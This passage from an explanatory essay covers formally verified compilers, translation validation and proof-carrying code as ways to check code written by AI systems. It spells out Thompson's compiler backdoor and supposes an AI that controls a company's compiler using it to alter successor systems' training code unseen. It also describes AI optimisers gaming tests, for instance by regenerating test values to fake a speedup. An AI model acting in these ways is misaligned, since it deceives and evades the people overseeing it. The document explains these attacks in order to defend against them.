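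On 64-bit ARM processors, the code CompCert generates runs at about 90% of the speed of code from GCC, a standard C compiler, at GCC's first optimisation level, and roughly twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. But CompCert does not optimise loops, so its generated code is slower for programs with many matrix computations, which make up most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, mention that developers adapted the verified operating-system kernel seL4 for CompCert and found the result too slow.

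Each new optimisation needs a new proof, though AI systems may make these proofs much less work. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes having Claude write, in about four days, a 7,800-line proof for one pass of another verified compiler. A comparable proof had taken her several months by hand.

CompCert is most useful where a wrong translation would do far more harm than slow code. According to its project page, CompCert qualified in March 2026 for use on a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time that using a particular compiler had counted towards the certification of critical avionics software. The nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert for reactor protection systems.

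### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues ran the best-known independent test of CompCert as part of a three-year study of C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. A test script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums they print of the program's variables. If one compiler's version prints a different checksum from the majority, that compiler probably has a bug.

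This works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where compilers may choose between several options. Csmith avoids them by analysing each program while generating it and by adding run-time checks.

The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Even with optimisation turned off, 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared.

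CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Csmith found six that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified stage that prepares C programs for the verified passes. For example, CompCert got the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong when the 1 came from a certain kind of logical expression. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the proof held for the model but not for the real chip. The assembler rejected the faulty instructions, so neither bug produced a wrong program.

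Leroy then extended the verified part to cover more of C's implicit conversions. By early 2011, the researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could not find any wrong-code bugs. It had none of the optimisation bugs they had found in every other compiler.

This is strong evidence that the proofs work, but Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamically allocated memory. The result therefore gives no direct evidence about how CompCert compiles the floating-point arithmetic in AI models. CompCert's developers added a full formal treatment of such arithmetic in 2012.

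*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviewed the bugs found since. None were in the verified parts. Most were in the final stage, where unproved code expands some operations and prints the assembly text. For instance, CompCert printed the inputs in the wrong order for some instructions that multiply and add in one step. Another bug affected how compiled programs copied blocks of memory on four kinds of processor, and the faulty programs compiled and linked without warning.

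*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a repair to that part of the compiler. Framatome's automatically generated C code does a lot of memory copying, and CompCert's optimisations could not improve those copies. A modified version of CompCert expands them in a proved pass and can merge neighbouring ones. The change was meant to speed up the code, and it also shrinks the trusted base.

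### CakeML, a compiler that compiles itself

CompCert's theorem is about the compiler as its developers defined it in Rocq. To get a runnable program, they have Rocq translate this definition into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then produces the machine code. If the OCaml compiler has a bug, the CompCert that people run may differ from the one in the proof.

CakeML closes this gap. It compiles a version of the programming language ML, and its developers ran it on itself inside the proof assistant HOL4.

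1. The developers define the compiler as a mathematical function *comp* in HOL4 and prove the correctness theorem for it.
2. A tool turns *comp* into a program *p*, written in CakeML's own language, and proves that *p* computes *comp*.
3. HOL4 works out *comp*(*p*), with a logical proof for each step of the calculation. The result is a particular string of bytes, *b*.
4. By the correctness theorem, *b* behaves as *p* does, and *p* computes *comp*. So *b* is a working compiler.

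The proof therefore covers the exact bytes that the machine runs, which the CakeML project calls a verified binary. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reports that CakeML can produce machine code for six types of processor. The Pancake compiler, for low-level systems code, reuses the later stages of CakeML. Its correctness theorem assumes that the program has enough stack space, the memory it uses for function calls.

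HOL4 is an ML program, and *Metamath Zero* (2019) pointed out that CakeML did not support enough of ML to compile it. An ordinary compiler therefore remained part of the trusted base.

### Trusting trust

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how a compiler can hide a backdoor that appears in no source code. An attacker could use such a compiler to add a secret password that opens every account on a system.

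1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts the secret password.
2. The attacker also makes it check whether it is compiling a compiler, and if so, insert both of these changes into the output.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting program as the system's compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source and deletes the altered version.

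Anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler gets another compiler with both changes. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler doesn't reveal the changes, and rebuilding everything from source doesn't remove them. Someone would have to examine the machine code to find them. An AI system that controlled a company's compiler once could use the same trick to alter the training and deployment code of every later system, even if people reviewed all the source.

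CompCert's proof does not rule out a hidden backdoor, because an attacker could have tampered with the OCaml compiler that builds it. CakeML's bootstrapping offers much better protection. HOL4 calculates the compiler's bytes from its definition, without using an earlier CakeML program, and the theorem describes how those bytes behave, so a hidden backdoor would make the theorem false. The attacker would have to corrupt HOL4, or the compiler that built it, so that HOL4 accepted a false proof. Running the proof assistant on itself does not remove this risk. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) explains that a bug in a prover might allow it to prove that it has no bugs.

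David A. Wheeler developed another defence, *diverse double-compiling*, which needs no proof about the compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler program and *s* its published source, and suppose that compiling *s* with *A* produces an exact copy of *A*. The defender also needs a second compiler, *T*, of independent origin.

1. Compile *s* with *T* to get a program *X*. If *T* is honest, *X* behaves as *s* specifies, although its bytes differ from those of *A* because *T* generates different machine code.
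2. Compile *s* again, this time with *X*, to get a program *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, byte by byte.

If *A* has no hidden change, *A* and *X* are two versions of the same compiler, so they produce the same output from *s*, and *Y* is identical to *A*. If *A* has a hidden change that it passes on to its copies, *Y* lacks that change and does not match *A*. The method requires *T* to compile *s* correctly and each compiler to give the same output every time it compiles the same source. *T* can have bugs or even backdoors, as long as they do not affect this test.

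Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, formally proves that the method works under these assumptions. He also demonstrated the method on GCC and on a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted.

A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, which may still contain mistakes or a backdoor in plain view. The method also depends on the two compilers being independent, which could become harder to ensure if AI systems from the same family write both. Verified bootstrapping proves more about the compiler but relies on the proof assistant. Defenders can use both methods, using double-compiling to check the compiler that builds the proof assistant.

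### Compilers as a small case of self-improvement

In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Adam Chlipala (2026) proposes self-compiling compilers as a test case for AI systems that design their successors. A compiler can already improve itself by producing a faster version of its own code, and it is clear what a correct compiler must do. Compilers also matter commercially because companies use ones such as XLA and Triton to produce the code that runs AI models.

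His safety argument is by induction. Let *s* be the source code of a compiler that has been proved correct, and let *C*₀ be a correct compiled version of *s*. Compiling *s* with *C*₀ produces *C*₁, compiling *s* with *C*₁ produces *C*₂, and so on.

- *C*₀ is correct.
- If *Cₙ* is correct, then *Cₙ*₊₁ behaves as *s* does. Since *s* is a correct compiler, so is *Cₙ*₊₁.

Every later version is therefore correct. If a person or an AI system rewrites the source, they must prove that the new source is also a correct compiler. Compiling it with the previous version then preserves that correctness in the machine code. Small errors cannot build up over the generations, because each version has to satisfy the original theorem and not merely resemble the version before it. This assumes that the rules for checking proofs stay fixed, since a system that could change them would raise further problems about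 self-reference.

The argument carries over to AI systems only in part. A compiler's output should behave as its source does, but people build a successor AI system to do things that its predecessor could not, so someone would have to specify which properties must stay the same. Chlipala warns that even a compiler that satisfies the usual theorem could leak secrets through its choice between permitted outputs, or through timing.

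Chlipala also thinks that existing verified compilers are too simple to be a realistic test, because they lack large-scale search and parallelism. Engineers who speed up AI software usually can't go straight to the best design, so they try many alternatives. Without search, self-compilation soon stops producing anything new. If a compiler always gives the same output for the same input, *C*₁, *C*₂ and all later versions are identical as long as the source does not change. But if a compiler searches for good code within a time limit, a faster version can try more candidates and may find a better one.

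Such a search takes a lot of computation, so Chlipala expects the compiler to need to run many computations at once, as deep learning does. This makes the proof harder, because parallel computations can finish in a different order on each run, and the compiler must be correct for every order. CompCert's theorem does not even cover parallel programs as input. Search may be easier to handle, since the compiler can leave it to unproved code, as long as it then checks the chosen result against the source.

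## Checking each translation instead of the translator

*Translation validation* means checking a compiler's output against the source after every run, instead of proving the compiler correct in advance. A separate program, the validator, tries to prove that the output refines the source, meaning that the source allows everything the output can do. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input on which the output does something the source does not allow) or "unknown". Because of Rice's theorem, a sound validator that always finishes must sometimes return "unknown".

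The validator doesn't depend on how the translator produced its output, so the translator can be a compiler with bugs, a random search or an AI system.

### The first validators

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the method in *Translation Validation* (1998). They objected that proving a compiler correct tends to freeze its design, because even a minor revision means redoing the proof. Their tool checks C code generated from SIGNAL, a language for control systems. An analyser compares the two programs and produces either a proof or a counterexample. A much simpler program then checks the proof, so a mistake in the analyser cannot cause an incorrect translation to be accepted.

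One of their example programs reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number. In SIGNAL, each count is a single step, while the C version takes several instructions, so most of its intermediate states match nothing in the SIGNAL program. The two match whenever the C program reaches one line. The proof shows that if they match at one visit to that line, they match at the next. Proofs of verified compilers use the same simulation argument, but for all programs instead of one.

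*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the idea to GCC without modifying the compiler. Its validator compares a program before and after each compiler pass, matches the parts that probably correspond, and tries to prove that the two versions behave alike. Necula ran it while GCC compiled itself and the Linux kernel, more than 8,500 functions in all. The validator is 10,500 lines of code and took about as much effort to write as one compiler pass. Checking a pass took roughly four times as long as running it.

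Necula saw few false alarms for most optimisations, but some caused them in about 10% of functions. The validator relied on each branch in the new code being a copy of one in the old code, so it handled loop unrolling poorly. It flagged two known GCC bugs, although one of those warnings came with three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines.

### An example with 8-bit numbers

A signed 8-bit number lies between −128 and 127. If arithmetic wraps around, 127 + 1 gives −128. Suppose a compiler replaces *x* × 2 with *x* + *x*, and the test *x* + 1 > *x* with "true".

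Let *src*(*x*) and *tgt*(*x*) be the results of the original and the new code, and let *U*ₛ(*x*) and *U*ₜ(*x*) mean that the original or the new code has undefined behaviour on input *x*. The new code refines the original if, for every *x*,

*U*ₛ(*x*) ∨ (¬*U*ₜ(*x*) ∧ *src*(*x*) = *tgt*(*x*)).

An SMT solver searches for solutions, so the validator gives it the opposite statement and asks whether any *x* satisfies

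¬*U*ₛ(*x*) ∧ (*U*ₜ(*x*) ∨ *src*(*x*) ≠ *tgt*(*x*)).

Any solution is a counterexample. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the new code refines the original.

With wrap-around arithmetic, nothing in the first replacement is undefined, so the formula reduces to *x* × 2 ≠ *x* + *x*. Solvers usually turn such a formula into a circuit over the eight bits of *x*. Doubling moves every bit one place to the left. Adding *x* to itself does the same, because each column adds a bit to itself and carries that bit into the next column. The results always agree, so the formula has no solution. If overflow is undefined, the replacement is still valid, because both versions overflow for the same values of *x*.

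With wrap-around arithmetic, the solver finds *x* = 127 for the second replacement, since −128 > 127 is false. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so *U*ₛ(127) is true and the formula excludes that value. No other solution exists, so the replacement is allowed. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* introduces Alive2, a validator for the LLVM compiler that checks refinement rather than equality because compilers often change a program's meaning in allowed ways.

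With larger numbers, solvers can get stuck on formulas that look easy. Dividing *x* by *y*, rounding down and multiplying by *y* can never give more than *x*. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that Alive2 ran for two hours without proving this for unsigned 32-bit numbers.

LLVM adds a further complication called "undef", which mostly stands for the contents of memory that a program has not yet written to. An undef value can differ each time the program reads it. If *x* is undef, *x* × 2 is always even, but *x* + *x* can be odd because the two reads may disagree. The first replacement then adds a new behaviour and is not a refinement. To cover such cases, let *N*ₛ and *N*ₜ stand for the free choices in each version. For every input *I* and output *O*, the validator must show that

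(∃*N*ₜ. *tgt*(*I*, *N*ₜ) = *O*) ⇒ (∃*N*ₛ. *src*(*I*, *N*ₛ) = *O*).

### Loops

An ordinary solver formula describes a fixed number of steps, but a loop may run any number of times. One remedy is *bounded unrolling*, in which the validator replaces the loop with, say, 64 copies of its body and ignores any run that needs more. The guarantee then doesn't cover longer runs, and an untrusted author could exploit this. For example, if a reward routine reads an answer one character at a time, a rewritten version that gives full marks to every answer longer than 1,000 characters would pass a check with 64 copies.

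The other remedy is an *invariant*, a statement that stays true at every repetition. Liao and colleagues give the example of a loop that starts with *x* = ⌊*n*/*a*⌋ and *q* = 0, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. As long as *x* is at least *b*, the loop subtracts *b* from *x* and adds 1 to *q*. It then returns *q*. The optimised program returns ⌊*n*/(*a* × *b*)⌋ directly. With *n* = 100, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the loop starts from 33, subtracts 4 eight times and returns 8, which is also 100/12 rounded down. The invariant is

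*q* + ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ = ⌊*n*/(*a* × *b*)⌋.

- At the start *q* is 0, and dividing by *a* and then by *b*, rounding down each time, gives the same result as dividing by *a* × *b* and rounding down once.
- Each repetition lowers ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ by 1 and raises *q* by 1, so the sum doesn't change.
- At the end *x* is less than *b*, so ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ is 0 and *q* equals the optimised result.

These three checks cover any number of repetitions, as long as *a* × *b* is not zero and does not overflow. The invariant is hard to find, but the translator can often supply it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) modified parts of LLVM to output a proof with each translation, and a verified checker then examines the proof. If the translator supplies a wrong invariant or proof, the check may fail, but a sound checker will not accept bad code.

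### What Alive2 found in LLVM

LLVM does most of its optimisation in an intermediate language between source code and machine code. Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares each function in this language before and after an optimisation, unrolling loops a limited number of times. It is designed to work automatically, without changes to LLVM, and to avoid false alarms. It usually assumes that an unsupported feature could do anything, and it does not report a bug if the counterexample depends on that assumption.

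The team ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions that LLVM's developers use to test optimisations. LLVM's own tests on these functions rarely fail, but Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail. The team reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, and 28 had been fixed by the time the paper came out.

One bug affected code that adds four 8-bit numbers, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, with overflow undefined. LLVM rearranged the sum to calculate *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* first, because a processor can do those two additions at the same time. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and 0, adding them in the original order never overflows, but *a* + *c* is 200, which does. The developers fixed the bug by letting the new additions wrap round. Then 200 becomes −56, and adding −100 wraps round to the correct answer, 100.

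Other violations came from gaps in LLVM's language manual. The manual's description of how one instruction treats a kind of undefined value could be read in at least five ways, and different parts of LLVM relied on different readings. The team wrote or advised on eight corrections to the manual.

Lopes and colleagues also ran Alive2 while LLVM compiled five C programs, including SQLite, and limited each solver query to one minute. The table totals their results for the before-and-after pairs in which optimisation changed the function.

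| Outcome | Function pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violated refinement | 84 | 0.3% |
| Timed out | 5,472 | 23% |
| Ran out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Used an unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Alive2 therefore left more than three-quarters of the pairs undecided. Raising the time limit to five minutes increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. A company that accepted only proved optimisations would have had to give up most of them.

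Alive2 also misses some bugs. The team tested it on 36 known LLVM bugs, picked at random, and it found 29. It missed five because of a simplified assumption about memory, one because the program never ends, and one because the fault appears only after a loop has repeated about 65,000 times. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, reports 21 further LLVM bugs found with a more precise treatment of memory. According to its documentation, Alive2 does not support optimisations that span several functions and may give false counterexamples for them.

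### Proving the validator correct

Alive2's results depend on about 23,000 lines of C++ and an SMT solver, and neither comes with a proof of correctness. A *verified validator* has such a proof, which covers the validator but not the optimiser. Its developers show once, in a proof assistant, that whenever the validator accepts a source program *S* and an output *C*, *C* refines *S*.

Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Xavier Leroy developed validators of this kind for CompCert. One checks instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. The validator runs the original and reordered code with symbols in place of numbers and compares the final expressions.

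| Step | Original | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* := memory at *A* | *p* := memory at *A* |
| 2 | *q* := *p* + 1 | *r* := memory at *B* |
| 3 | *r* := memory at *B* | *q* := *p* + 1 |
| 4 | *s* := *r* × 2 | *s* := *r* × 2 |

In both versions, *q* ends up as (memory at *A*) + 1 and *s* as (memory at *B*) × 2, so the validator accepts the new order. Besides comparing final values, the validator must check that the new version adds no operations that could fail. If a program calculates 1/*y* and then overwrites the result, the final values do not show that the division could have failed.

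A compiler can run the optimiser, call the verified validator, and keep the unoptimised code if the validator rejects the result. The combination is then correct whatever the optimiser does. CompCert chooses registers in a similar way. Unproved code assigns them, and a proved checker verifies the assignment.

According to course notes from the University of Washington, the basic trade-off is that a verified compiler requires work once, while translation validation requires work at every compilation. A verified validator requires some of both.

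| | Verified compiler | Unproved validator | Verified validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by its developers | Covers the compiler | None | Covers the validator |
| Extra work per compilation | None | One check per translation | One check per translation |
| After a change to the optimiser | Developers must update the proof | The old validator may still work | The old validator and its proof may still work |
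| Software in the trusted base | Proof assistant and unproved compiler stages | Validator and any solver it uses | Proof assistant and unproved compiler stages |

All three also depend on correct definitions of the two languages. For an AI system that keeps changing its optimiser, a verified validator seems the best fit, because its proof does not depend on how the optimiser works. The validator still has to recognise what the optimiser did, so a new kind of optimisation may need a new validator.

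### Optimisations written by AI systems

When an AI system speeds up an existing program, the original can serve as the specification, so nobody has to write one. Most AI optimisation projects have instead relied on tests, which AI systems can learn to exploit. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) mentions an apparent sixfold speedup in which the new program regenerated the test values instead of storing them.

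Several projects check the model's output with Alive2. *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite loops so that each step processes several items at once. One rewritten loop passed its tests, but Alive2 showed it was wrong. According to Ye and colleagues, Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of this system's test programs and refuted the others or left them undecided.

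*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) describes a model trained to postpone calculations until a program needs the result. If Alive2 rejects a rewrite, the model gets the error report and tries again. The researchers observed no changes in program behaviour, but only 9.8% of the test programs ran at least as fast as the versions from the hand-written optimiser that the model had learned from. Alive2 also checks loops for only a limited number of repetitions.

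Using a language model as the judge is much riskier. Ye and colleagues cite T-LLM, a system that combines a bounded checker with such a judge and has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

Language models can also write the proofs. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which uses GPT-5.5 to check LLVM optimisations. For each one, the model tries to complete a refinement proof in the proof assistant Lean and, in parallel, looks for a counterexample. An ordinary program first sets up the proof and handles the routine cases. Lean's kernel, the small part that checks each proof step, must then accept the finished proof. Trivet also checks that the model has not changed the theorem or added axioms.

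The researchers tested Trivet on 148 optimisations, half of them valid. It proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It could not decide the other one, which replaces a loop that adds *x* to a total *n* times with the product *x* × *n*. This optimisation fails when *n* is 0 and *x* is the result of an earlier undefined operation. The loop then never uses *x* and returns 0, but the multiplication uses *x* and gives an undefined result.

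On 30 valid optimisations without loops and with fixed number sizes, Trivet proved all of them and Alive2 proved 20. The researchers chose half of these because solvers find them hard, so 20 out of 30 is not Alive2's usual success rate. On the 15 easier ones, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. Trivet's proofs for code without loops cost $1.47 on average, or $13.23 when the model had to write the whole proof itself. A company could use a solver first and pay for a model's proof only when the solver fails. Trivet does not yet support memory operations and handles only one simple form of loop.

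Ye and colleagues asked AI agents for larger changes, including new algorithms. The agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, were given functions written in Lean and had to write a faster version of each, with a proof that it always returns the same result. They succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. The median speedup over all 189 was about 12%, but a few were much larger. The largest, about 128,000-fold, came from replacing a repeated sum with a formula, much as *n*(*n* + 1)/2 replaces 1 + 2 + … + *n*. For the other 33 functions, the agents produced no faster version with a proof. When a proof attempt fails, the new code may be wrong, or it may be correct but hard to prove so.

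The researchers then had agents translate existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and optimise 17 of them. The agents made 92 proved improvements, which sped up 47 of the 51 test tasks. The average speedup across all 51 was about 12%, but the optimised Lean programs still ran at only about 15% of the originals' speed. The proofs also compare only Lean versions with each other, so the initial translation into Lean was tested but not proved correct. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, describes formal verification of all such transformations at scale as costly and unsolved.

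A program proved equal to the original also has the original's mistakes. If the old reward routine sometimes returns "not a number", so does the faster one. Exact equality also rules out many ways to speed up numerical code, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Ye and colleagues leave proofs of approximate equality to later work, and Trivet does not support floating-point numbers.

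## Code that arrives with its own proof

A translation validator compares a new program with an original that people already trust. Often there is no such original, for instance when an AI system writes a program from scratch. *Proof-carrying code* instead requires the author to attach a proof that the program obeys rules published by the receiver. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced it as a way to add programs to an operating-system kernel, which is also the purpose of eBPF. The eBPF verifier has to analyse a program to establish that it is safe, whereas the receiver of proof-carrying code only has to check the author's proof.

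### Policy, condition and proof

The exchange between the *producer*, who supplies the code, and the receiver has five steps.

1. The receiver publishes a *safety policy*. It defines what the program may assume when it starts, which operations are safe and which proof rules the producer may use.
2. The producer runs a tool called a *verification-condition generator* on the machine code. It outputs a logical formula, the *verification condition*, which is provable only if the code obeys the policy.
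3. The producer proves the formula and sends the code and the proof.
4. The receiver runs its own copy of the generator on the code and checks that the proof is a valid proof of the resulting formula.
5. If so, the receiver runs the code as often as it likes without monitoring it.

The receiver has to regenerate the formula, because a dishonest producer could otherwise send unsafe code with a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) points out that the producer does the hard work only once, however many times the code runs.

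To justify step 5, Necula and Lee imagine a processor that checks every memory access and halts if the policy forbids the access. They prove that this processor never encounters a forbidden access when running a program whose verification condition has a proof. A real processor, which makes no such checks, therefore runs that program identically.

### A packet filter and its proof

A packet filter examines each packet of data that arrives from the network and decides whether an application should receive it. It runs inside the operating-system kernel, so a read outside the packet could expose other programs' data. Suppose the policy guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes, the minimum for an Ethernet network, and allows an 8-byte read at offset *r* only if

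0 ≤ *r* and *r* + 8 ≤ length.

The filter below, simplified from one by Necula and Lee, accepts packets addressed to port 80. The position of the port number depends on *h*, the length of an earlier part of the packet. The code calculates *h* by taking four bits from the packet and multiplying their value by 4, so *h* lies between 0 and 60.

| Line | Code | What must be true before this line |
|---|---|---|
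| 1 | Read the 8 bytes at offset 8 and calculate *h* | 16 ≤ length, and the condition for line 2 holds for every *h* from 0 to 60 |
| 2 | *r* := *h* + 16 | If *h* + 24 ≤ length, then 0 ≤ *h* + 16 and *h* + 24 ≤ length |
| 3 | If *r* + 8 > length, reject the packet and stop | If *r* + 8 ≤ length, then 0 ≤ *r* and *r* + 8 ≤ length |
| 4 | Read the 8 bytes at offset *r* | 0 ≤ *r* and *r* + 8 ≤ length |
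| 5 | Accept the packet if the port number is 80, and otherwise reject it | Nothing |

The generator fills in the last column from the bottom up. Line 4 needs the policy's condition for a read. The filter gets past line 3 only if *r* + 8 ≤ length, so the condition for line 3 includes this as an assumption. For line 2, the generator replaces *r* with *h* + 16, and for line 1 it adds the condition for the first read. Including the guarantee about packet length gives the verification condition:

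For every length ≥ 64 and every *h* from 0 to 60, 16 ≤ length, and if *h* + 24 ≤ length, then 0 ≤ *h* + 16 and *h* + 24 ≤ length.

The proof has three steps.

1. The length is at least 64, so it is at least 16.
2. *h* is at least 0, so *h* + 16 is too.
3. The remaining requirement, *h* + 24 ≤ length, is the same as the assumption.

The third step is trivial because the author put the right test in line 3. Without that test, the filter would be unsafe, because if *h* is 60, the second read ends at byte 84, but the packet may be only 64 bytes long.

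A real proof needs one more step, because 64-bit addition wraps around. If *r* could be 2⁶⁴ − 8, the processor would calculate *r* + 8 as 0, and the test in line 3 would allow the read. The proof must therefore show that *r* is never that large, and here *r* is at most 76.

For a program with loops, the producer also has to send an invariant for each loop. The receiver doesn't need to trust these invariants, because the producer must prove them as part of the verification condition.

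### Altered code and altered proofs

If an attacker intercepts the filter and deletes line 3, the receiver's generator produces a formula that requires *h* + 24 ≤ length in every case. That formula is false when *h* is 60 and the length is 64, so it has no proof if the proof rules are sound. The old proof proves a different formula, so the receiver rejects the filter. If the attacker alters only the proof, the receiver rejects it unless it still proves the right formula, in which case the code is still safe.

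But if the attacker changes the port number in line 5 from 80 to 443, the verification condition stays the same and the receiver accepts the filter. The filter reads only the bytes the policy allows, but it delivers the wrong packets. Necula and Lee call their programs "completely tamper-proof", which is true only of the properties in the policy. A receiver who wants to know that the code is exactly what the producer sent also needs a digital signature.

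### The first experiments

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters in hand-optimised assembly code and checked them on a 175 MHz workstation.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size including proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
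| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help, but it sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic. The proof checker was only about five pages of C.

The researchers then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The filters were about ten times as fast as those written for eBPF's predecessor, BPF, which interpreted each instruction and checked memory accesses as the filter ran. They were about 25% faster than filters protected by *software fault isolation*, which inserts checks into the machine code. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time taken to check the proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF (about one second of traffic at the time), and after 28,000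 packets compared with fault isolation (about half a minute).

The tenfold gain would probably be much smaller today, because Linux usually compiles eBPF programs to machine code. The four filters had no loops. The researchers also tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine, and had to write the loop's invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and checking its proof took 3.6 ms. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. They also warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program size, though this did not happen in their tests.

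### Compilers that write the proofs

A *certifying compiler* produces a proof along with each compiled program. Unlike a verified compiler, it does not itself have to be proved correct, but its proofs usually cover only a few properties, such as memory safety.

*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler for a safe subset of C. It outputs assembly code annotated with each function's input and result types and an invariant for each loop. A generator then computes the verification condition, and a theorem prover proves it. This is easier than proving facts about an arbitrary program, because the compiler has already done similar reasoning. For example, it removes an array bounds check only after establishing that the index is always in range, so the prover just has to prove the same fact.

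On eight test programs, Touchstone's proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the code. Compilation took 72% of the total time, finding the proofs 22%, and generating the conditions and checking the proofs 3% each. The compiled programs were on average about 10% faster than GCC's and 12% slower than those from the manufacturer's own compiler, although neither compiler checked array bounds. In two of the eight programs, Touchstone had to keep some bounds checks because removing them would have required complicated facts about the whole program. It did not support floating-point numbers, so it could not have compiled most of the arithmetic in AI training.

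Checking the proofs also helped the developers find many compiler bugs early. They came across only one that the checks could not reveal, because it produced code that was wrong but type-safe.

### Typed assembly language

A compiler can also supply types with the code instead of a separate proof. In a *typed assembly language*, each place that a program can jump to has a type describing what the registers must hold there, for instance that register 3 holds the address of a pair of integers. The receiver's type checker goes through the instructions and checks that every jump satisfies the type at its destination. The compiler has to preserve type information through every stage, whereas ordinary compilers discard it early.

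Morrisett, Crary and colleagues developed TALx86, a typed assembly language that covers much of the instruction set of Intel's 32-bit processors. Types are compact and easy to check, but they suit some properties better than others. According to Necula and Lee, this approach still had trouble establishing memory safety when the compiler had removed array bounds checks.

### Removing the condition generator

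In the original method, a bug in the verification-condition generator could lead the code's producer to prove, and its consumer to check, the wrong formula. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) notes that one such generator had 23,000 lines of C, and that proving it correct by machine would be daunting. His foundational version doesn't use a generator.

Appel instead defines the processor in logic. Let *s* ↦ *t* mean that executing one instruction takes the machine from state *s* to state *t*, where a state consists of the contents of all registers and memory. The policy is part of this definition. In the packet filter, an 8-byte read would have a next state only if 0 ≤ *r* and *r* + 8 ≤ length, even though the real processor would carry out any read. A state *s* is then safe if the machine can never get stuck from there:

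∀*t*. (*s* ↦\* *t*) ⇒ ∃*u*. *t* ↦ *u*

Here *s* ↦\* *t* means that the machine can get from *s* to *t* in any number of steps. The producer has to prove, using only basic logic and a few axioms of arithmetic, that the program always starts in a safe state.

Appel's definition of a large part of the Sparc processor's instruction set takes about 1,600 lines. An instruction that the definition leaves out has no next state, so the receiver may reject a good program that uses it but will not accept a bad one. The producer can also use a new programming language, because the language's typing rules are no longer part of the trusted base. Appel and Felty showed in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* how a producer can prove such rules as lemmas and send them with the rest of the proof.

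| Version | What comes with the code | What the receiver must trust, besides the policy and the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A proof and loop invariants | Condition generator, proof rules and proof checker |
| Typed assembly language | Types | Typing rules, type checker and assembler |
| Foundational | A longer proof, starting from basic logic | Proof checker, its few axioms and the definition of the processor |

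The smaller trusted base made the proofs much harder to produce. According to Princeton University's history of the project, also titled *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel's group and its collaborators worked from 1999 to 2005 before they had all the parts of a system that compiles Standard ML, a relative of CakeML's language, into Sparc machine code with a proof of memory safety.

### Why signatures and sandboxes spread instead

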